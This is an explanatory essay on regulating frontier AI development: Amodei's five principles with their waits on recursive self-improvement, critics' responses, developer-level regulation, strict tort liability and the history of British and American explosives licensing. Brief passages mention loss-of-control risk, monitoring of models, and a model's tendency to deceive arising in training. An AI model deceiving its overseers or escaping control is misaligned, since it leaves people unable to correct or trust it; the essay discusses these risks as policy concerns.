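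*Certified Safe* cites two further dangers to justify extending the check back to training. Thieves may steal a model during development, and a company may deploy one without approval, for instance internally. The paper acknowledges that such unapproved deployment would be hard to prevent. It also expects difficulty in writing a complete list of requirements, designing reliable experiments, using a compute threshold to screen out safe models, and keeping the burden on American innovation low.

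Dean Ball thinks the lack of clear requirements has already caused trouble. His June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, *What Should Be Done*, argues that a new, nominally voluntary executive order had in practice created a licensing system for the release of frontier models. The government had suspended access to Anthropic's newest model and appeared to be confining OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. Nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to gain approval, so Ball expected officials to refuse every request. He was writing about release, but an official deciding whether to permit training would have even less to examine.

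PauseAI suggests licensing large training runs, capping their size, or requiring proof of safety in advance. It would also restrict the distribution of chips and the publication of new model designs. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would instead require engineers to hold a licence to build commercial AI products. Their profession would set technical and ethical standards and police itself. Sharma hopes this would shift control over design from profit-seeking companies to the engineers.

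A limit on pace slows development without stopping it. The basic reason for such a limit is that progress in safety takes time, according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040. A reader's comment on one of the group's posts quotes another option, under which only AI systems that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The reader objected that developers would build up more capable models without learning how they behave in the real world, and that it is hard to say when a model's training has ended.

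A ban rules out certain systems however carefully anyone builds them. Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. The essay Keep the Future Human argues that nobody could control superintelligence, and so proposes preventing it through global limits on the computation used to train and run models. Assessments and permits depend on a careful developer being able to make its model safe enough, and supporters of a ban do not believe this is possible for superintelligence.

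### Amodei's five principles

In his second essay, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei calls for assessment, a power to block training and a limit on pace, but he rejects a ban. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and its benefits are great. He also believes companies can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

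He heads Anthropic, which the rules would bind. The company had listed its shares eleven days earlier, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put its value at around $1.3 trillion. Strict rules could cost it a great deal, although rules that also held back its rivals might benefit it.

Diario TI and a Japanese report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), describe the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

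1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security when they release a frontier model, and also when they start to train one or start to use it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside bodies that the government licenses, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use.
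3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, on the pattern of bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company with a much more capable new model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next generation. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

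Amodei wants the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep the process from accelerating out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helped build another. This is formally a rule about use, since it forbids one use of a finished model, but its purpose is to control how companies make the next one.

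The power to block training in Amodei's principles is weaker than the permission that *Certified Safe* would require. Under *Certified Safe*, a company could not start training until the regulator agreed. Under Amodei's principles, it could start once it had assessed the risks, and the authorities would have to step in to stop it. The difference matters most when the regulator is short of staff or evidence, because its delays would hold up training only under *Certified Safe*.

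The fifth principle depends on where the thresholds are set. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability to a cap on computing power. His essay proposes no specific thresholds, and he would leave them to an agency such as CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one, and a company that complied with every rule would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

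Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow a lighter version of these rules. It delayed *pretraining*, the long first stage of a training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to protect its weights better and improve alignment. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its precautions still fall short in January. Amodei said no specific security incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are to follow.

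The company is also trying a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it may use the model for safety and security research but not to make the model's successors more capable. Amodei admits that this is much less than he wants the law to require, and he presents all of these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

### The response to Amodei

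*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Several critics wanted more regulation than Amodei had proposed. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that judging models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may pose. They warn that companies would continue dangerous work "but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. This objection counts equally against Amodei's testing and thresholds and against *Certified Safe*. It is weaker against the 60-to-90-day wait, which would apply to a much more capable model even if it had passed every safety test.

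Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, supports compulsory risk assessments but doubts that anyone can design a report that unwilling companies couldn't game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeping another for its real decisions. Evaluators embedded in a company might catch this, but Mowshowitz finds that companies have not shown them everything an employee sees, partly to protect intellectual property. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, gives an example. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's progress in capabilities had nearly doubled over the past year, mainly because the company used its own AI, but Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons. Amodei's third principle would make access compulsory, but it would still need to settle whether a company may keep trade secrets from the evaluators.

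Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waits are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the essay would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. His concern has some basis, since a 90-day wait would by itself still allow about four generations of models a year, although training and testing each one would take further time. The nine-month lag the AI Futures Project has considered is at least three times as long. Amodei would presumably answer that the agency could extend the wait, so its initial length matters less if the agency is willing to use that power.

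Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI agrees with many of the essay's proposals but does not trust Anthropic. He writes that the company has supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams describes it as an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock infers that Anthropic wants to race towards recursive self-improvement with as little oversight as possible. He suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. The five principles could be sound even if Bullock is right about Anthropic, but Congress would be less likely to enact them if the company lobbied for something weaker.

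Others reject the rules altogether. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. This resembles Howard's fear of an all-powerful licensing board, and the essay's main protection against that danger is a demand for clear procedures. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules aimed at them and shut out competitors, Freedom Bunker reports. This objection is less convincing, because Amodei would exempt smaller companies until they came near the frontier.

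Within hours of the essay, OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman instead proposed limiting superintelligence through standards that companies would agree among themselves, with no specific role for government, according to Diario TI. Companies could adopt such standards quickly, but any company that declined to join would be free to carry on.

Legislation may come too late. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post estimated that an enforceable federal rule would take four to six years, because Congress is slow to pass contested statutes and agencies then routinely spend 12 to 24 months writing regulations. Another reader replied that Congress had passed laws within days of the September 2001 attacks. If the first reader is right, developers would train several more generations of models before any of Amodei's principles had legal force.

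## The case for regulating the company, or making it pay for harm

Amodei's principles would bind only companies at or near the frontier, so a statute based on them would have to define that group. Bills such as SB 1047 applied a compute threshold to the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the test on the developer's spending instead. The law would then regulate the developer as a business, much as it regulates a bank, regardless of which model the company was training or what customers did with it.

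Other legal scholars would let the company decide how to build its models but make it pay for any damage. They rely on a rule that American courts have long applied to blasting, under which a blaster must pay for the damage even if he was careful.

### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the compute threshold in SB 1047 became outdated almost as soon as Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through a question before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Models of this kind also do better with more computing time for each question, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

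Training computation is also hard to define. A developer may use one model to generate data for another, restart a failed run from an earlier point, or let a model keep learning after release. Legislators would have to decide whether each of these counts, and if states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not another. It would also be hard to base the law on a dangerous property instead, such as a tendency to deceive, because researchers disagree about how to measure such properties, and a company that came under the law only by finding one would have a reason not to look.

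Some dangers do not lie in any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable autonomous agent that knows nothing about dangerous pathogens and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Under a rule that assessed each model separately, both could pass even though they might be dangerous together.

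Rules on use would miss most of these dangers too, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such rules to burden far more businesses. They propose deciding whom to regulate by looking at the company instead. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on broad, general-purpose models would count towards the total. The figure is illustrative, and a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computation. Some state laws now use a developer's revenue in a similar way. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and a high threshold spares start-ups.

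Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier AI developer resembles a bank, because it keeps altering its systems and a flaw in one model can spread if the company uses that model to build or monitor others. Banks and insurers also change their products constantly, and mismanagement at a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Much of the law on them therefore applies to the institution, with some duties depending on its size. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, since a manufacturer's later actions do not normally make a medicine riskier once it has left the factory. The comparison with banks suits a company that runs its models as a service, but published weights are more like a medicine because the developer can no longer change them.

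A law aimed at companies could be mild or strict. A mild one would require a developer to report any dangerous abilities it had found, both at regular intervals and before any decision likely to add substantially to the risk, so nobody would have to decide whether a modified model counted as a new one. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspection. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose whom to regulate but take no position on which of these laws is best, so a legislature that adopted their proposal would still have to decide whether a covered company needed permission to train a model.

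A company could try to escape such a law by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators are already familiar with this tactic. Banking law, for example, treats companies under common control together, and there are so few firms at the frontier that an evasive restructuring would be easy to notice.

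Small firms with dangerous models are a harder problem. The California report gives DeepSeek as its example of a small developer with an influential model. If dangerous abilities become cheap, many companies could have them while spending far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer. They think strict rules on possessing and using powerful models might become necessary, but that such rules would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They would also invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. A legislature could cover some of these firms with a mixed trigger, for instance by also regulating any company that has trained even one model above 10²⁶ operations, though that would bring back the difficulties of counting computation.

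Ball set out a fuller position in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* in April 2026, after Anthropic announced it was withholding Mythos from general release because of the model's hacking ability. He argues that such a model is both a weapon and ordinary business software. He rejects nationalisation partly because foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and a government project might be unable to employ them. He rejects licensing because no single body could understand such a wide range of risks, and because both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on whoever held that much power. But he also thinks the hands-off policy that worked for computers and the internet is unlikely to work for AI.

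His middle course combines national transparency rules for the most serious risks, government testing for threats to national security, and a network of private organisations that would inspect the largest developers. The inspectors would check whether a company's claims about its safeguards were true, so a company that truthfully promised very little would pass. The inspectors would also need better access than METR has had at Anthropic.

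### Why a careful blaster still pays

*Tort law* lets people who suffer harm sue those who caused it. Usually they must prove *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement. Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model instruction for juries, gives blasting as its example of an activity whose operators must pay for harm however careful they were. The instruction makes an exception for people who knew the danger and chose to take part.

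The rule also covers stored explosives. On December 7, 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine outside Anchorage, damaging buildings more than two miles away. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide an earlier theft. The magazine stood on federal land set aside for storing explosives and apparently complied with federal regulations. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of Alaska nevertheless held both the company that leased the magazine and the company that operated it liable. It reasoned that a business that creates an unusual risk for its own benefit should bear the loss, rather than its neighbours. The crime did not excuse the companies, because intruders had broken into their magazines at least six times before and an explosion was the very risk that made storing explosives dangerous.

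A developer whose weights were stolen might face the same argument. But the Alaskan explosion happened at the store, while somebody who steals weights would usually do the damage elsewhere, perhaps months later and after further training. A court might find the connection between the developer and the damage too remote.

For other activities, many American courts follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under section 519, anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" must pay for the resulting harm even after taking the utmost care, but only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. Section 520 lists six factors for a court to weigh:

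1. whether there is a high risk of some harm;
2. how likely it is that the harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care would fail to eliminate the risk;
4. how uncommon the activity is;
5. how unsuitable it is for the place where it happens;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Alaskan judges thought the storage met five of the six factors and that the other was debatable. But they declined to base their decision on the list, because courts had already settled the matter for explosives in more than a century of cases. One judge disagreed and would have applied the factors each time. Maine's highest court did adopt sections 519 and 520 in a dispute over blasting damage, *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*, which Open Casebook reproduces. A few states have treated storage more leniently than blasting and impose strict liability only if the explosives were stored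 in an unsuitable place.

Plaintiffs have had little success outside explosives cases. *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (Boston, 1999) reviewed roughly 100 decisions and found the doctrine close to extinction. Claims usually failed on the third factor, because judges held that reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They often did so without hearing evidence, and left the plaintiff to prove negligence. Much depended on how they described the activity. No amount of care makes it safe to store petrol in a leaking underground tank, but care can make underground storage in general safe, and most courts chose the broader description.

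The fourth factor, whether the activity is uncommon, creates a different obstacle. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) finds that courts have called many dangerous activities common, including running a dam, transporting hazardous substances and setting off fireworks. He knows of no other country with this restriction and would abolish it. He argues that a risk is no smaller because many people create it, and that the rule exempts the activities whose accidents happen most often.

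Shavell gives two reasons for preferring strict liability for activities that are dangerous even when people take care. First, it encourages precautions that a court could not easily demand. A construction firm that must pay for every crane accident may replace an old crane, even though a victim would struggle to prove that the crane was unfit. Second, it affects how much of the activity people undertake. A careful blaster who never pays for accidents has no financial reason to blast less, but if he had to pay for all of them, he would blast only when the job was worth the risk. Strict liability for AI could therefore influence whether a company makes a model at all, even without a law against making it.

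### Applying the rule to AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts or legislators to make this change. In his magazine essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier development to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer article, identifies two weaknesses in present American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can seldom award *punitive damages*, which exceed the victim's loss.

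Negligence could be very difficult to prove if, as MacCarthy and Beier say, nobody yet knows how to align an AI system reliably, because a plaintiff could hardly identify an available precaution that the developer failed to take. The lack of a reliable method would help a claim under section 520, because it suggests that reasonable care cannot remove the risk.

It is less clear whether frontier development is common. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and the Restatement treated explosives as uncommon because comparatively few people make, store or use them. But Shavell notes that under the newer third Restatement, even one company's work can count as common if it is pervasive in the community, as gas pipelines are. A chatbot service with hundreds of millions of users looks more like a pipeline network. Courts could therefore reach opposite results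 about the same model, depending on whether they treat training or the service as the activity.

### When liability is too weak

Strict liability deters a company only if it expects to pay. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with safety rules set in advance and identifies four considerations for choosing between them.

Liability works better than rules when companies understand their risks better than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Rules work better when officials know as much or more, when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims might never sue, perhaps because they cannot tell who injured them. Liability has the advantage in administrative cost, because courts act only after somebody suffers harm, while inspectors must visit everyone, including those who would never have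 had an accident.

For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know far more than officials, which favours liability. Liability is also usually cheaper to administer than regulation, but that matters less here because a regulator would have only a handful of companies to inspect. A developer may escape a lawsuit, especially if an anonymous user of open weights did the damage, and this favours regulation.

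A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause may have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, which is an expected loss to society of $100 million. If the company is worth $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million. A precaution that cost $50 million and removed the risk entirely would leave society $50 million better off, but the company would rationally refuse it because it would be spending $50 million to save itself $10 million.

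How much of the harm a company could pay for depends on its size. A company worth $1 trillion could in principle pay $100 billion in damages. If a court valued each life at $10 million, a pandemic that killed a million people would leave the company owing $10 trillion, which it could not pay. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to sue.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which compensation would be impossible. He would make companies pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose that the company in the example, which escapes paying for $90 million of expected harm, also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident through the same fault. If a court added $9 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the company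 would face a 1 in 100 chance of paying that sum, an expected cost of $90 million, and taking the precaution would save it money. But the punishment would almost wipe out a $10 billion company over an accident that may have hurt few people, and judges might be reluctant to impose it.

By February 2026 Weil was also proposing that companies be required to carry insurance, with more required for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). An insurer covering the whole $100 billion would have to charge at least about $100 million, and could offer a discount to a company that took the precaution. Punitive damages would deal with risks too large to insure.

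Critics pointed out that a company might respond by preventing the minor accidents, which cost it money and serve as warnings, without doing much to prevent a disaster. Weil acknowledged the problem in the comments under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base the punitive award heavily on how much preventing the minor harm would also reduce the risk of the catastrophic one. The formula is sensible, but a court would need evidence about a disaster that has never happened. If the disaster came without a minor accident first, there would be no case in which to apply the formula.

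Lawyers also disagree about how central liability should be. Weil (2024) wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until a regulator has proper rules in place. He thinks liability addresses the central problem, which is that developers create risks that other people bear. An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams takes the opposite view. It argues that company law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested because it assumes that insurance, compensation funds or regulation will deal with harm to others. Since nobody can compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, the article calls for licences in advance, and for directors to face personal liability if they override safety findings.

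Besides requiring permission beforehand or payment afterwards, the law can punish an act whether or not it causes harm. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorts legal methods by the kind of sanction, who enforces it, and the stage at which it applies. An authority can step in before an act, after the act, or only after harm. With explosives, it could refuse a permit for a magazine, fine the owner for leaving it unlocked, or make the owner pay after an explosion.

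Punishing the act can solve the problem in the numerical example. If inspectors always noticed when the company skipped its $50 million precaution, a fine slightly above $50 million would be enough to make it take the precaution. If they noticed one time in ten, the fine would have to exceed $500 million, which a $10 billion company could still pay. But the authority would have to know which precaution to require, and for AI alignment it may not. Preventing the act requires less knowledge of precautions, but it stops projects that would have done no harm.

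*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that it is generally best to combine rules with liability. Officials know too little about each risk to set perfect rules, and liability alone gives companies too little reason to take care, because they may never have to pay in full for the harm they cause. When both are in force, a rule can require the precautions that officials understand, and liability gives the company a reason to look for others.

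### When a rule on one company makes another careless

A legislature that chooses rules must also decide which company in the supply chain they should bind. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this choice as a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's model for uses such as hospital care. A regulator first sets minimum safety levels for one or both companies, which then agree how to share the revenue. The developer chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist either adds to that safety or drops out, in which case neither company earns anything. Each company's costs rise steeply with the amount of safety it adds, but a safer product earns more.

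In the simplest version, safety is a single number and both companies have the same costs. The table applies the paper's equations to that version, assuming they split the revenue equally.

| Minimum safety level | Level the developer reaches | Level of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
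| 0.30 for the developer | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, each company contributes half of the product's safety. When the law requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer stops spending on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. The developer saves money and still collects half the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work for almost no profit, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was with no law. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, some weak rule on the specialist alone has this effect for any split of the revenue that gives both companies a share.

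A rule on the developer alone raises safety modestly. With suitable rules on both the developer and the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn more than before. They could not have achieved this by promising each other, because once the developer had spent its share, the specialist would have gained by doing less than it had agreed. A binding rule removes that incentive, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

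This is evidence only against weak rules on use. In the game, a minimum at or above the level the companies would have reached anyway cannot lower safety. The better result for rules on both depends on customers paying more for safety, which they may not do if they cannot observe it or if the victims are strangers. The game also lets the specialist make up for anything the developer neglects. A hospital supplier could test an AI model's medical advice, but it probably could not remove a tendency to deceive that arose in training, so a careless developer may do more harm than the game implies.

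*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* proposes a similar division of duties without using a game. It predicts that the original developers will have to guard against dangerous changes by others, for instance by limiting what customers can modify, though they may also restrict harmless changes as a result. Governments could rely on tort law for the companies making the changes, after clarifying how it applies to them. That would keep regulation narrow but might not control the risk, so the paper proposes keeping direct duties in reserve for companies that can still make a model unacceptably dangerous.

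## What explosives law controls

Explosives law also divides duties along a supply chain, from the factory to the quarry. It contradicts Perault's claim that governments have regulated what people do with a technology and left its manufacture alone. Parliament has regulated the making of gunpowder since 1772, and both Britain and the United States now require licences for commercial manufacture. But neither country requires a licence from everyone who makes an explosive, and these exceptions matter as much as the rule when comparing explosives with AI.

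### How Britain came to license factories

British explosives law began with limits on storage. An Act of 1719 forbade anyone to keep more than 600 pounds of gunpowder in London, Westminster or their suburbs, according to Waltham Abbey Royal Gunpowder Mills' *History of Explosives Legislation*. Dealers got round the limit by dividing their warehouses into small rooms, so a few years later Parliament banned this and cut the limit to 200 pounds. The Act of 1772 was the first to cover manufacture. It banned one type of mill and limited how much powder a maker could process under a single pair of millstones. Parliament said in the preamble that it wanted to encourage the trade, which was valuable for commerce and defence, but also to prevent explosions in badly built mills.

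The modern system followed two disasters. On October 1, 1864, two barges exploded at Erith, on the Thames, while men were loading them with gunpowder, and then the *magazine* (explosives store) exploded too. About ten people died, according to Standing Well Back's *Echoes of the Past*, a post on the history of explosives. An army engineer who inspected the neighbouring magazines found one with its door open and nobody in charge. A man walked past smoking a pipe, and boys regularly sold matches from door to door.

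The Home Secretary then sent another officer, Colonel Boxer, to inspect gunpowder works. Boxer reported in 1865 that nobody could reasonably expect firms to pay voluntarily for more than ordinary precautions. AI companies that fear falling behind their rivals face much the same problem.

On October 2, 1874, a barge carrying five tons of gunpowder and six barrels of petroleum blew up on the Regent's Canal in London, killing its crew and destroying a bridge near the zoo. Parliament passed the Explosives Act the following June. The explosion was one cause of the Act, but the Home Secretary, Richard Cross, told the Commons that the previous government had already been considering the subject (Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates). Major Vivian Majendie, who investigated the canal explosion and helped to frame the Act, had found that no rules governed the manufacture, storage or transport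 of several large groups of explosives (Hansard, Lords debate). The new Act started with factories, although neither the Erith explosion nor the canal explosion began in one.

### The Explosives Act 1875

Under section 4 of the Act, officially printed under the heading *Explosive Substances*, people could make gunpowder only at a factory that was already operating lawfully or held a licence. Section 39 extended the rule to all other explosives. Anyone who broke it could forfeit the powder and its ingredients and be fined up to £100 for each day of manufacture. A prosecutor did not have to show that the maker intended harm or that anyone had been harmed. Section 4 made one exception, for a small quantity of gunpowder made "for the purpose of chemical experiment and not for practical use or for sale" (printer's errors corrected).

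To open a factory, an applicant sent the Home Secretary a draft licence and a scale plan. Section 6 listed what the draft had to specify:

1. the boundaries of the site and its distance from other buildings;
2. the position and construction of each building and protective mound;
3. the processes, and where on the site each one would take place;
4. the largest amount of gunpowder, or of partly mixed ingredients, in each building at one time;
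5. the largest number of workers in each building.

The Home Secretary could reject the application outright. If he approved it, the local authority held a hearing at which neighbours could object, and an applicant unhappy with the outcome could appeal to the Home Secretary. The licence took effect only once the Home Secretary was satisfied that the builders had followed the plan. Cross wanted this central check because the local licensers were mostly country gentlemen, who did their best but had no real knowledge of the dangers.

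All five items on the list are about accidents. They limit how likely an explosion is, how far it can spread and how many people it can kill. The applicant did not have to say who would buy the powder or what they would do with it. The Act therefore controlled the making of explosives mainly because the work itself is dangerous, and it did little about misuse.

The requirements grew lighter as the quantity fell. The table combines the Act's rules with the quantities that Cross gave the Commons.

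| Activity | What the law required |
|---|---|
| Running an explosives factory | A licence from the Home Secretary, with the local authority's assent |
| Running a small firework factory, with no more than 500 pounds of fireworks on site | A licence from the local authority |
| Storing between 224 pounds and two tons of gunpowder for a business such as a mine | A licence from the local authority |
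| Selling gunpowder from a shop holding up to 200 pounds | Registration with the local authority |
| Keeping up to 30 pounds of gunpowder for private use | No licence or registration |

The 30-pound allowance covered keeping gunpowder but not making it. A man could store that much shop-bought powder at home without telling anyone, but he broke the law if he made even one pound there for his own shooting.

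Under section 105 of the Act, anyone who broke up, repaired or altered an explosive also counted as a manufacturer. However, mine and quarry owners could prepare charges for their own use without a factory licence if they worked in a separate workshop, kept little explosive in it and did not turn one kind of explosive into another. A similar rule for AI would treat heavy fine-tuning as making a model and exempt minor adaptation.

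Section 45 let a licensed manufacturer make a new explosive similar to the one in his licence, on a small scale and only for trial, if he notified the Home Secretary as soon as he had made it. Because he gave notice only afterwards, officials had no chance to forbid the first batch. An inventor without a factory could rely only on the exception for chemical experiment.

Section 43 gave the government its strongest power. If the government judged an explosive dangerous enough, it could ban people from making, keeping, importing, transporting or selling it, either absolutely or without a special licence. It could do this before any accident had happened and without a new statute. But section 43 did not let it absolutely ban work that an existing factory's certificate allowed, so established makers had more protection than new ones.

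Government inspectors could enter a factory by day or night and take samples. Nobody with a financial interest in the explosives trade, or a patent connected with it, could be an inspector. If an inspector found something unnecessarily dangerous that no rule covered, he could order the occupier to fix it, and an occupier who disagreed could go to arbitration. This power helped because nobody could write a complete list of requirements beforehand, a difficulty that *Certified Safe* also expects in licensing AI.

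Occupiers had to report accidents to the Home Secretary immediately. He could order a formal investigation, with power to summon witnesses and demand documents, and he had to publish the report. If an explosion destroyed a magazine, the owner needed his permission to rebuild it. The annotated text of the *Explosives Act 1875* (1993) shows that 1974 regulations repealed most of the sections on inspectors and inquiries, as Britain moved to a general system of workplace safety.

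The Act did not apply to explosives that the Crown made or held, just as the Act of 1772 had not applied to mills on the King's land. Private makers, by contrast, could still be sued for nuisance or injury even if they had complied with every term of their licences.

Captain Nolan, an MP, also raised in Parliament the complaint that Perault and Ng now make about small firms. He objected that a penalty of £50 a day for breaching a licence would suppress all the small manufacturers. According to Hansard, Cross answered that the previous penalties had been higher and that manufacturers approved of the bill, though anyone worried about regulatory capture would expect them to approve.

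### Making explosives for a criminal purpose

In April 1883, during a bombing campaign by Irish republicans, the Home Secretary Sir William Harcourt told the Commons that the 1875 Act had been written to prevent carelessness and was of little use against crime. He said ten people sharing a lodging house could lawfully keep 300 pounds of gunpowder or 150 pounds of dynamite between them. The police in Birmingham were holding a man for making nitroglycerine. If they released him, he could register to keep 60 pounds of dynamite, and the local authority could not refuse him (Hansard).

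Before 1883, making explosives to commit a serious crime was an offence with a maximum sentence of two years. Harcourt's bill, which became the Explosive Substances Act 1883, raised the maximum to 20 years for anyone who made or possessed an explosive intending to endanger life or cause serious damage to property, whether or not an explosion took place.

Another clause dealt with cases in which the prosecution could not prove intention. If somebody made or knowingly possessed an explosive in circumstances that raised a reasonable suspicion that he had no lawful object, he faced up to 14 years unless he could show that he had one. Harcourt compared this with the law on burglars' tools, under which a man caught at night with a picklock had to explain himself. In return for putting this burden on the accused, the bill allowed him to give evidence in his own defence and required the Attorney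 General's consent to any prosecution.

The bill also covered ingredients and equipment. Harcourt argued that the police would otherwise have to watch a man keep the ingredients in separate rooms and wait until he combined them. He acknowledged that many of the materials were innocent in themselves, but said nobody would be punished for having them unless the circumstances were suspicious. A dye works could therefore lawfully keep the same chemicals that it would be a crime for a bomber to keep in his lodgings.

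In *R v Copeland* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that private experiment and self-education can be a lawful object under the 1883 Act, as long as the person has no unlawful purpose.

The licensing rules of 1875 lasted in amended form into this century. The Explosives Regulations 2014 now govern explosives in Great Britain. They forbid people to manufacture explosives without a licence, subject to listed exceptions, and they add a quantity limit to the old exception for experiment. A person may make up to 100 grams at a time for laboratory analysis, testing, demonstration or experiment, but not for practical use or sale. Some of the older detail has gone. The schedule in the Irish Statute Book's *Explosives Act, 1875* barred certain gunpowder stores within two miles of a royal residence. A former licensing official, writing in Waltham Abbey Royal Gunpowder Mills' *Explosives Acts*, could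 not find that rule in the 2014 law.

### Business and private making in the United States

Under American federal law, anyone in the business of making explosives, whether to sell them or to use them in that business, needs a manufacturer's licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). A person who makes explosives for personal, non-business use does not. ATF's *Explosives Questions and Answers* gives the example of a farmer who mixes an explosive to clear obstacles from his own field. He needs no manufacturer's licence, but a contractor who mixes the same product in the same way to remove stumps from other people's fields does need one.

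The farmer still needs a federal licence or permit to obtain a detonator or transport the mixed explosive. People buying finished explosives also need a licence or permit. The least demanding kind, a limited permit, allows six purchases a year from sellers in the buyer's own state.

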